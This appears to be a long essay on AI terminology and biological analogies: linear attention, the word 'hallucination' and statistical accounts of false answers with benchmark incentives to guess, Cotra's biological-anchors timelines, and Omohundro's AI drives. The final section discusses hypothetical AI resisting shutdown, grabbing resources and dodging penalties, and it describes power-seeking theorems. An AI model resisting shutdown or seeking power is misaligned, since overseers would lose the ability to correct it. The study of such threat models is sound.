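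A statistician would naturally ask whether another K might work better. Suppose K is a simple product, φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is some fixed transformation. The sum over earlier tokens can then be regrouped:

Σ (φ(q)·φ(kᵢ)) vᵢ = φ(q)ᵀ (Σ φ(kᵢ)vᵢᵀ)

The bracket on the right doesn't contain the query, so the computer can keep it as a running total instead of comparing every pair of tokens. With this method, called linear attention, doubling the length of a text only doubles the work.

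The terms "query", "key" and "value" come from a third description, in which the operation looks up entries in a memory. The running total is then a memory of fixed size, which raises the question of how to erase old entries. Some later designs subtract what is stored under a key before writing a new value there.

People who called the operation "attention" developed most of these alternatives, and nobody seems to have rejected one for being unlike human attention. Nobody had arrived at the transformer through the plainer name either. Shalizi, who prefers that name, acknowledges that many able researchers worked on kernel methods for years without achieving anything comparable to modern language models.

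## Hallucination: what the word implies about false answers

Like "attention", "hallucination" came to AI from psychology, but its meaning has been much less stable. Some of the engineers who first used it were describing something they wanted a program to do. Around 2000, it referred to software that sharpened blurred pictures of faces by adding plausible detail. It now usually means fluent language model output that is false or unsupported by its source. Critics say the word makes false answers look like symptoms of a disturbed mind. A statistical account from 2025 explains many false answers without referring to minds.

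### From faces to chatbots

Pearson (2024), in *Why “Hallucination”?*, found two separate lines of early use. In image processing, the word described what a program was meant to do. Eric Mjolsness's 1985 thesis on cleaning up fingerprint images began with a network that produced clean, fingerprint-like patterns from random input, a stage Mjolsness called hallucination. "Hallucinating Faces," presented by Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade in 2000, described an algorithm that enlarged a small picture of a face by inventing the pixels it lacked. All the added pixels counted as hallucinated, including any that matched the real face.

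In text processing, "hallucination" described a fault from the start. John Tait used the word in 1982 for the behaviour of FRUMP, an early text-parsing program that sometimes found what it expected in a text, regardless of the actual content. Tait's main complaint was that FRUMP gave no sign of difficulty. He thought it would probably be better for the program to produce no analysis and report that it could not process the text.

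The word came back into use with neural networks. In 2015 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that text-generating networks could "hallucinate" web addresses and mathematical proofs. Machine translation researchers then used it for translations unrelated to the source sentence, especially those that appeared after a tiny change to the input, such as a misspelling. According to *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023), such failures are rare on clean text and lie at the extreme end of translation "pathologies". *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) looks for their "symptoms". Earlier researchers did not use the medical language. One comparison, quoted in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), said that neural systems tend to "sacrifice adequacy for the sake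 of fluency".

Summarization researchers broadened the term. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) explains that a summary contains a hallucination if the document does not support some part of it, even if that part is true. Suppose an article reports that a mayor opened a bridge. A summary that says she closed it contains an intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the source. A summary that correctly adds her age, which the article never mentions, contains an extrinsic one. Most of the definitions from 2019 and 2020 in *AI Hallucinations* (2024) likewise compare the output with a source text, not with the world.

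A chatbot often has no source text, so people compare its answers with the facts. By that standard, the mayor's correct age is no longer a hallucination. Theorists have used yet another standard. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the framework of *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

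By 2023 "hallucination" was so common in the news that some people thought a *New York Times* article from that February had coined it. The writer Naomi Klein argued that AI's promoters chose the word because it made their machines seem more impressive. Pearson also dislikes the word but points out that computer scientists coined it, more than once, decades before chatbots were sold, so its history doesn't support the idea of a plot.

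### A dagger, a mirage and other names

A person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* uses the example of Macbeth, who sees a dagger floating towards him. Macbeth's sight normally works, so the dagger is a temporary failure. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, warn that the word can suggest that a language model also perceived reality and then stopped perceiving it correctly. But a model produces true and false sentences by the same procedure, predicting one token after another, and that procedure doesn't have to break down to produce a false sentence. The metaphor fits translation a little better, because a translation system has an input that it can get wrong, while a chatbot that gives a false birthday from memory hasn't misperceived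 anything.

Some doctors object that using "hallucination" for a product's errors may add to the stigma of schizophrenia, which people associate with hallucinations. *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports an exchange of letters in which a critic named Thornton proposed "confabulation" instead. Brender, who replied, agreed that "hallucination" was stigmatising and "should be abandoned". This objection applies whether or not the word misleads engineers. Switching to "confabulation" only partly meets it, because that is also a clinical term.

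The words proposed to replace "hallucination" suggest different remedies. One is confabulation, which in medicine means that a patient with memory gaps produces false memories without intending to deceive. The natural remedy is to supply the missing information, for example through a web search, or to detect the gap. Some researchers have given the word a measurable meaning. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses it for arbitrary answers that change when someone repeats the question. A test based on this definition would miss a false answer that the model gives every time.

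The same paper notes that this fault in short answers is also called "fabrication". The word doesn't imply anything about perception or memory, and it encourages people to check the output, as an editor checks a citation. But it can suggest an intention to deceive.

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 for replacing "hallucination" with "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt explains that liars misrepresent the facts or their own beliefs, whereas bullshitters misrepresent what they are trying to do. They don't care whether their statements are true. If this describes chatbots, their true answers are bullshit as well, and correcting individual errors won't solve the problem. Users would have to distrust every answer, or developers would have to build systems that respond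 to truth. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt's concept applies only to agents. The description also fits a model less well if developers have trained it further on whether its answers are correct, rather than only to imitate text.

Anna Mills and Nate Angell prefer the word "mirage" because it places the illusion in the user, like a traveller misled by what he sees, rather than in the machine. On a podcast from information labs, Angell said that people still need a separate word for incorrect outputs, which is a reason not to call everything a chatbot produces bullshit. The remedy, according to The Tech Humanist Show, is critical thinking by users. This is sensible advice, but users cannot tell a false birthday from a true one just by reading it, and the word "mirage" offers little guidance to developers.

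In *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) reject the terms "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit". They argue that any metaphor for chatbot errors should come from something other than the human mind.

### Facts that appear once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) keeps the word "hallucination" but treats false answers as ordinary statistical errors. The researchers, three from OpenAI and one from Georgia Tech, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though his birthday is in autumn.

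Their explanation begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They assume for the sake of argument that the text contains no errors, and compare writing a valid statement with the easier task of recognising one:

1. Take a test set in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors.
2. Use the language model as a judge. If it gives a statement a probability above a fixed threshold, count its verdict as "valid".
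3. If an error scores above the threshold, the model will sometimes produce that error.
4. If a valid statement scores below the threshold, the model has given too little probability to something true, and the missing probability must go elsewhere. Much of it goes to errors.

Mistakes in judging therefore lead to mistakes in writing:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and possible errors. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their actual share of the text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because otherwise the model could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

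Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to tell correct spellings from incorrect ones. But no pattern predicts a person's birthday, so a model that has never seen the date has no way to pick it out of 365.

To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues used a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. The share of observations that occur only once in a sample estimates the chance that the next one will be new. Suppose a body of text states people's birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those statements are about people whose birthdays appear only once. Then about 20% of further statements of this kind would be about people whose birthdays the text has never given. A model that imitates the text will supply birthdays for such people about as often, and nearly all of them will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a pretrained model to get at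 least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The exact theorem is weaker for small samples, because it subtracts a term that shrinks as the number of training examples grows. With 20% of facts appearing once and δ close to zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million.

Some other false answers are not caused by a missing fact. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The model receives the word in chunks such as D/EEP/SEE/K and has no direct access to the letters. DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason step by step, spelled the word out and counted one. The word "hallucination" covers both the false birthday and the miscount, though a model can avoid the miscount by working more carefully and can avoid the false birthday only by finding the date or declining to answer.

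The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. But it would imitate the training text poorly, and pretraining rewards close imitation. Developers can change a model's behavior with further training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* lists the claim that hallucination is inevitable as a common misconception, because models can decline to answer.

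### What the scoring rewards

The further training reduces hallucinations but hasn't eliminated them, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. On 100 questions where a model has a 10% chance of being right, abstaining earns nothing, while guessing earns about 10 points and produces about 90 false answers.

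Now suppose a wrong answer costs three points and "I don't know" still earns zero. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

which is positive only if p is above 0.75. At 60% confidence, answering loses 0.6 points on average, and at 80% it gains 0.2. For any penalty L, the break-even point is L/(1 + L), so a penalty of one means answering above 50% and a penalty of nine means answering above 90%. Exam boards have used such penalties for years. Kalai and colleagues would add them to the main tests and state the penalty in each question, so that a model can adjust to it.

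Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on four leading models with 4,326 factual questions. They also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answered each question twice, judged whether the answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | The same with safeguard |
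|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

On the ordinary test, the safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, but anyone who ranked models by accuracy would have rejected it. When the penalty was stated, the safeguard improved every model's score. Without it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of three and nine, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

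Kalai and colleagues also use a metaphor, comparing models to students who bluff on an exam. But the comparison passes the rename test, because the expected score is 4p − 3 whether or not the model resembles a student.

### Signs that an answer is a guess

Better scoring can help only if something in the model distinguishes what it has learned from what it is making up, and interpretability research suggests that something does. Kalai and colleagues cite studies, starting with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which a model's internal activations, the numbers passing between its layers, helped predict whether its answer was correct.

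OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 agree with this. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities matched how often it was right. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, which may have hidden some of the information. The success of the two-answer safeguard is further evidence, since a model's answers disagree more often when it is guessing.

Predicting errors from a model's activations doesn't show that the same signal affects whether the model answers. The four models' negative scores suggest that they use the signal badly, even when given the penalty for an error. Still, a usable signal fits poorly with the picture of a mind that has lost touch with reality, and it suggests that developers can train models on when to answer.

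### Error rates in 2026

Published hallucination rates vary widely because they measure different things. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 first gave a rate of 4.2%, then 2% later that day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). That month the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for the same model, down from 92% for its predecessor.

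Most of that gap probably comes from harder questions and a different denominator. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks difficult factual questions and leaves correct answers out of the rate, which is

wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + unanswered)

A model that answered 99 out of 100 questions correctly and got the last one wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%, while a model that refused every question would have a rate of 0%. On an earlier version of the test, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy that Artificial Analysis had yet measured, 67.2%, and a hallucination rate of 72.6%, which means it answered roughly 24% of all questions incorrectly.

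In November 2026 the lowest rates on the current version were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon also had the best net score, which adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer. Its net score of 54 implies that it got about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1, with 68% accuracy and a net score of 46, got about 22% wrong. If wrong answers cost nothing, Fable wins. If they cost three points, Carbon scores about 45 and Fable about 2. (Neither model knew of such a penalty, so both might have answered differently.)

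Newer models don't always do better on this measure. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessor's overall result, but it answered more often when uncertain, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Accuracy-based tests reward models for answering when they are uncertain.

### Whether the word got in the way

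United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* asserts that the word slows progress towards more reliable AI. The historical record offers little support for this. Tait used the word in 1982 and, in the same report, in effect recommended abstaining. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, wrote of hallucinations and "pathologies" and attributed them to rare training examples and errors in the training data. The 2023 paper that first derived the result about facts seen once has "hallucinate" in its title. These researchers borrowed the medical word and still looked for statistical causes.

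The mathematics is not evidence that the word caused a delay either. Turing's estimate was seventy years old by 2023, but language models had only recently become fluent enough for the problem to matter to the public. Exam boards had known for decades that a test without penalties for wrong answers rewards guessing, so no one needed a new theory to see this. Developers had a simpler reason to keep such tests, since accuracy is easy to measure and advertise.

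The word could have done harm by making hallucination seem like a separate disorder, so that it seemed natural to build a separate test for it and leave the other tests alone. Researchers did build many such tests, and Kalai and colleagues argue that these can't outweigh the far more numerous tests that reward guessing. But none of the papers discussed here gives the word as a reason for this choice, and researchers routinely build separate tests for faults with plainer names. The evidence is too thin to show that the word delayed anything, and it suggests that the word mostly accompanied the research rather than shaping it.

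Testers have also begun to change how they score false answers, but they still use the word "hallucination". *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis's main index dropped a general-knowledge test scored on accuracy alone and added AA-Omniscience, which penalises wrong answers but not refusals. One of its headline figures is still the "hallucination rate".

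## Forecasting AI from the size of the brain and the length of evolution

AI researchers have borrowed numbers from biology as well as words. Someone who knows how many calculations a brain performs can estimate when computers will match it, and might expect human-level AI at about that time. The most detailed forecast of this kind is the one Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. She gave even odds that AI would transform the world by about 2050. By 2026 that date looked too late, but most of the error measurable so far comes from assumptions unrelated to biology.

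### From the retina to the whole brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, because engineers already had programs that found edges and movement in pictures much as the retina does. In a 1998 article he estimated that matching a retina takes about 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times larger, so he estimated that matching it would take 10¹⁴. He expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s. His 1988 book *Mind Children* had projected human-level AI for about 2010, as Yudkowsky (2021) recalls in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*.

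The fastest supercomputers passed 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2005, but human-level AI did not follow. It also requires the right program, and Moravec's calculation left out the work of finding one.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, returned to the estimate with four methods and advice from more than 30 experts. One method counts signals between nerve cells. If the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses, each passes on about one signal a second, and imitating a signal takes about one operation (an addition or a multiplication), the total is 10¹⁵ operations per second. Uncertainty in the neuroscience widens this to a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, Carlsmith thought it "more likely than not" that 10¹⁵ operations per second is enough to match the brain's performance. This means that some possible program could do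 so on such a computer, even if nobody knows how to write it.

### A lifetime of learning

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computing is needed to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Each estimate, called a biological anchor, is based on a brain, a lifetime or evolution.

The simplest anchor treats growing up as a training run. A person takes about 32 years, or 10⁹ seconds, to reach peak productivity, so the total is

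10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

At 2020 prices, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, so this training run would have cost some $10 million.

Cotra thought the figure much too low, partly because programs already needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Babies may also start with knowledge built in by evolution, such as what a face looks like. Her other main objection was that if $10 million or even $1 billion were enough, some company would probably have spent it already.

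Cotra therefore multiplied the lifetime figure by about 1,000, with a long tail of higher values, and ruled out amounts of computing that companies had already tried. According to a 2022 summary of the report by the research group Epoch AI, the resulting median was near 10²⁸. She gave this anchor a weight of only 5%.

### Nematodes, genomes and brain-sized networks

The evolution anchor is an estimate of the calculations performed by all the nervous systems that came before ours. Animals with nerve cells have existed for about 600 million years, or 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, and performed 10⁴ operations per second. With 10²¹ such animals alive at any time, they performed 10²⁵ operations per second together, and 10⁴¹ in total. Cotra's anchor uses evolution only to estimate the amount of computation needed, not to predict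 what goals a trained system would have.

Three more anchors start from a neural network slightly larger than a brain. Cotra raised the brain's 10¹⁵ operations per second to 10¹⁶, because machines tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, and estimated how many training examples such a network would need:

training operations = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

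With 10¹⁴ examples of one second each, this comes to 10³⁰. The length of an example, called the horizon, is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network helped. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be years for learning to run a company. Cotra considered long horizons partly because natural selection had shaped some human abilities, such as learning quickly, over generations that each lasted years.

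The genome anchor also assumes a brain-sized program with a long horizon, but gives it only as many adjustable numbers as there are bytes in human DNA, about 750 million. Cotra doubted that researchers could design anything so compact.

| Anchor | Median training operations, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 20% |
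| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Network, horizon of days to decades | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

### From operations to a date

A training run of 10³³ operations would have cost ten quadrillion dollars in 2020, so the forecast date depended on how quickly it would become affordable. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and that every two to three years better methods would halve the number of operations needed. She expected companies to spend $1 billion on the largest training run in 2025, and to double that spending every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output.

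The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. Her best guess for the chance by 2036 was 18%, but *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* notes that her conservative settings gave 2% and her aggressive ones 45%.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) wrote that 2050 had been close to her overall view, not just the output of a model, and moved her median to 2040. One reason was that she had lowered the bar to AI that can automate AI research. Another was that she found it more plausible that short training horizons would be enough. In a published discussion in November 2023, her median for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs was 13 years away, or about 2036.

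### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Yudkowsky argued that the method fails however carefully one chooses the numbers, because brains and programs use computing so differently that we learn almost nothing from matching the totals. He compared it to forecasting from energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concluded that AI would arrive once computers could draw 20 watts. He also expected researchers to find new methods long before anyone could repeat evolution by brute force. Separately, he thought 2050 was too late.

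In *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review of the dispute, the blogger Scott Alexander offered a similar example. A Victorian scientist wonders when people will travel through space. The moon travels through space, so he measures it and predicts that spaceships will arrive when shipyards can build vessels that size.

This argument fails Hesse's causal condition, because the moon's size does not keep it moving through space. Computing power is a better choice than size, since networks trained with more of it do become more capable, in fairly regular ways. But that evidence comes from measurements of networks, and it supports only the use of computing power as the scale. Biology is supposed to show how far along the scale human-level AI lies, and Yudkowsky attacked that part.

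Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the report was most useful for setting limits. Epoch AI likewise described training one huge model as an unusually brute-force route to transformative AI, and so as a "soft upper bound" on its arrival. Evolution produced human intelligence without any plan, so a project that had as much computing and used it more cleverly would probably succeed. Cotra put the chance at about 90%. By her estimate, training AlphaStar in 2019 took less computing than one second of evolution, yet the program played StarCraft well, which is far beyond anything the earliest animals could do.

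The upper bound is weaker than it looks, because 10⁴¹ covers only nerve cells. Natural selection also needed bodies, food, predators and weather, and simulating them could take far more computation. Supporters of the bound also have to explain the median, since anyone who regards 2050 as an upper bound should expect transformative AI sooner than that. According to Alexander, Cotra saw reasons to treat the single-run scenario as an upper bound and others to treat it as a lower one, and settled on it as a central estimate.

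### What leading models used

Companies rarely publish how much computing they use, so the recent figures in this table are estimates by outsiders. The figures for GPT-4 and later models are rough, because they come from *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), which took them from a chatbot's summary of Epoch AI's work.

| Model | Year | Training operations |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 2019 | 10²³ |
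| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | more than 10²⁶ |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁵ |

Google's PaLM had therefore passed the unadjusted lifetime anchor by April 2022. It could explain some jokes and solve 58% of a standard set of school word problems. But it couldn't do most of what a 32-year-old does at work, so Cotra had been right to doubt that 10²⁴ operations would be enough.

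METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. On 20 November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the horizon on its largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

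Cotra and METR both use the word "horizon", but Cotra means the length of the examples a network must train on, while METR means the length of the tasks a finished model can do. A model might learn from short examples and still manage long tasks, and Cotra reported that several researchers thought predicting what comes next might make up most of the cost of training. METR's results therefore don't show that existing models have ruled out the anchor based on seconds, although Alexander concludes that they do in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

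GPT-5 used less computing for training than GPT-4.5 but came later. Some recent progress has come from letting models reason at length before they answer, which uses computing after training. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* counts this as the sort of new method that Yudkowsky predicted. Alexander thinks the change is too small to matter on a scale of a dozen tenfold steps. A commenter on the *Contra* post estimated that it saved about two years, but added that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. An anchor that counts only training operations will leave out gains of this kind.

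### Separating the errors

Transformative AI in Cotra's sense has not arrived, so nobody can yet say how many operations it takes, but her assumptions about growth can already be compared with events. Drawing on a 2025 report card by John Crox, Alexander found that she had been close on spending and on the price of computing, though she had not accounted for companies also making training runs longer. Her largest error was about training methods, which she expected to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year and which became about 3 times as efficient. With growth in computing included, she expected overall progress of 3.6 times a year, and the actual figure was 10.7. On a logarithmic scale, training methods account for about three quarters of the shortfall.

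Cotra had warned that she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". Her main source was a paper on image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because she thought progress on a narrow, well-defined test would overstate it. Later research found that efficiency had improved faster at the frontier than on that easy task, so even the unadjusted figure, about 1.7 times a year, would have been too low.

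The anchor with the largest weight, 3 × 10³⁴, is eleven tenfold steps above GPT-3. By a rough calculation, growth of 3.6 times a year would close that gap in 20 years, in 2040. Cotra's median was later than that because she expected growth to slow after 2025. Growth of 10.7 times a year would close the gap in 11 years, in 2031. Crox got a similar date, 2030, by putting measured growth rates into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model that also allows for AI speeding up AI research.

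Errors in the biology could also shift the forecast. According to Cotra, a tenfold change in the network's operations per second changes the training total about a hundredfold. If the brain's true figure were at either end of Carlsmith's range, 100 times higher or lower than 10¹⁵, the total would change by a factor of about 10,000. That would move the date by about seven years at the growth rate Cotra expected, or four at the actual rate.

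The choice of anchors has a similar effect. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research assumed that a network could be more efficient than a brain, cut the weight of the genome anchor from 10% to 1%, and gave the evolution anchor 3–5%. He also changed some of the growth rates, and his medians ranged from 2032 to 2041. Because he changed several things at once, it isn't possible to tell from his table how much of the difference is due to the biological assumptions.

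Alexander argues that the strangest anchors did little harm because the high and low ones cancel out. Keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the result. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* answers that an economist who gave a 10% chance to the return of Christ and another 10% to the arrival of rich aliens would not become credible just because the two cancelled out. This is a fair complaint about the method, and the nematode calculation gives grounds for it. But a poorly justified anchor can still be close to the right answer, and no one yet knows whether 3 × 10³⁴ is.

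Forecasters can keep the growth model without the biology. According to the same rebuttal, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo praised Cotra's framework but replaced the anchors with his own estimates of the computing required, and reached much earlier dates. Forecasters disagree about whether his later work, including the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, builds on hers. His dates look better than 2050 at present, but they also depend on a judgement about how much computing is enough, and he had no agreed way to measure that.

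### Effects on safety planning

The clearest evidence of the report's influence concerns what people believed. In a discussion of Open Philanthropy's past beliefs, someone who had seen some of its internal views wrote that in about 2020 its median estimate for transformative AI was roughly 30 years away. That matches Cotra's result, but it doesn't show that the report caused the belief. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post announcing the work, Cotra said that the report's conclusions did not yet reflect the foundation's "institutional view" and asked readers not to share its graphs widely.

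Epoch AI wrote in 2022 that people had "anecdotally" used the results in AI governance work, but it named no specific decision. The same year the Future Fund, another funder, linked to the report when it announced a prize for essays on its own AI forecasts. Both examples show that people planning safety work read the report and took it seriously.

Yudkowsky made a stronger charge in December 2025. He wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that badly reasoned timelines had been "in control of funding", and asked others to correct him if he was wrong. The reply about the 30-year median accepted that figure but denied that Open Philanthropy had aimed to promote it. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* says the report "probably" made policies worse. Neither critic identifies a grant that Open Philanthropy refused or a project it postponed because of the forecast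 date.

The report also had the opposite effect on some readers, who took it as a reason to start work on AI safety. Before 2020 many people had thought transformative AI was centuries away or impossible to predict, and an 18% chance by 2036 is high for an event with such large consequences. Funders would have felt free to wait only if they planned for the median date and ignored the chance of an earlier one.

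## Drives, survival instinct and self-preservation

Cotra took only quantities from biology, but other writers have used animal motives to predict what an advanced AI would try to do. Some expect it to protect itself, as animals do, and others expect it not to, because it has no animal ancestors. The best-known argument that it would protect itself doesn't depend on biology, although its author gave it a biological name.

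### The chess robot

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, avoid damage and acquire resources, even if those goals were harmless.

In a talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro gave the example of a robot built to play chess. Being unplugged would stop it from playing, so its goal gives it a strong reason to prevent that. More computers would help it find better moves, and its goal doesn't rule out stealing them. Omohundro said that, without careful design, the robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds that the robot would resist attempts to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

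Omohundro called these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In 2013 he described them more exactly as instrumental subgoals, which a system pursues because they help it achieve other goals, but he still compared them to human and animal drives.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) accepted the argument but called it the instrumental convergence thesis. According to the thesis, many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things, such as resources, because these would help them achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. In a footnote, Bostrom objected to the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug that willpower may occasionally resist. Most people file a tax return because not filing would cause trouble for everything else they want to do, but we wouldn't normally say they have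 a drive to file it.

Bostrom also stated conditions that are easy to overlook when self-preservation is called a "drive". An agent has a reason to survive only if its goal extends into the future and its own presence would help achieve it. Software that can copy itself may have no reason to preserve any particular copy. Bostrom thought that keeping its goals unchanged would matter more to such an agent than keeping itself running.

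### Without the word "drive"

Omohundro came close to carrying out the rename test himself. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) restates each drive without using the word "drive". For example, if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play when you are turned off, then you should try not to be turned off. He recalled that critics had nevertheless called the idea anthropomorphic or said that it applied only to evolved systems, and the word "drive" probably encouraged those objections.

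The argument passes the test, because the if-then sentence is just as convincing without the word. But it predicts that a particular system will resist shutdown only if several things are true:

- The system chooses its actions by their expected effect on a goal.
- It knows about the shutdown and can do something about it.
- Staying on would serve the goal better than being off.
- Nothing else the system values outweighs the benefit.

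Suppose a game-playing robot expects to win 100 more games if it stays on, and resisting its owner works half the time. Resisting is then worth 50 games. If the designers deduct a penalty of 60 games for any resistance, resisting scores −10 and the robot lets its owner switch it off. The robot then has no remaining urge to resist, whereas an animal that decides not to eat is still hungry. The word "drive" suggests a constant pressure that designers have to hold back, but the argument for expecting self-preservation supports only a calculation whose result can change.

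Omohundro would reply that penalties are hard to write. A system might avoid the forbidden action and get the same result another way, for instance by building a second machine to act for it. In 2008 he said an intelligent system would treat any barrier to improving itself as a problem to solve. The penalty in the example works only if it covers every form of resistance, and the designers may not think of them all.

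Someone applying the rename test more strictly would also question the word "goal". *Dreams of AI alignment*, an essay on suggestive names in safety research, quotes McDermott's original complaint, which gave GOAL as an example alongside UNDERSTAND. The word has an exact meaning for the chess robot, which has a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number) and picks the action with the highest expected number. Nobody has written such a function for a language model. Finding out whether the model behaves as if it had one requires studying its training and behaviour, not the chess example.

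### Counting goals

A system can prefer to stay on without having any instinct to do so. Suppose it can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others, and that its choice is permanent. We don't know what the system values, so we give each of the four outcomes a random value between 0 and 1. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value, so staying on is best for three goals in four.

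Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this kind of counting into a theorem, which they published in its final form in 2021. They wanted to find out whether worries about power-seeking rest on anthropomorphism, as critics had suggested. They defined the power of a situation s as the agent's average ability to get what it might want from there:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

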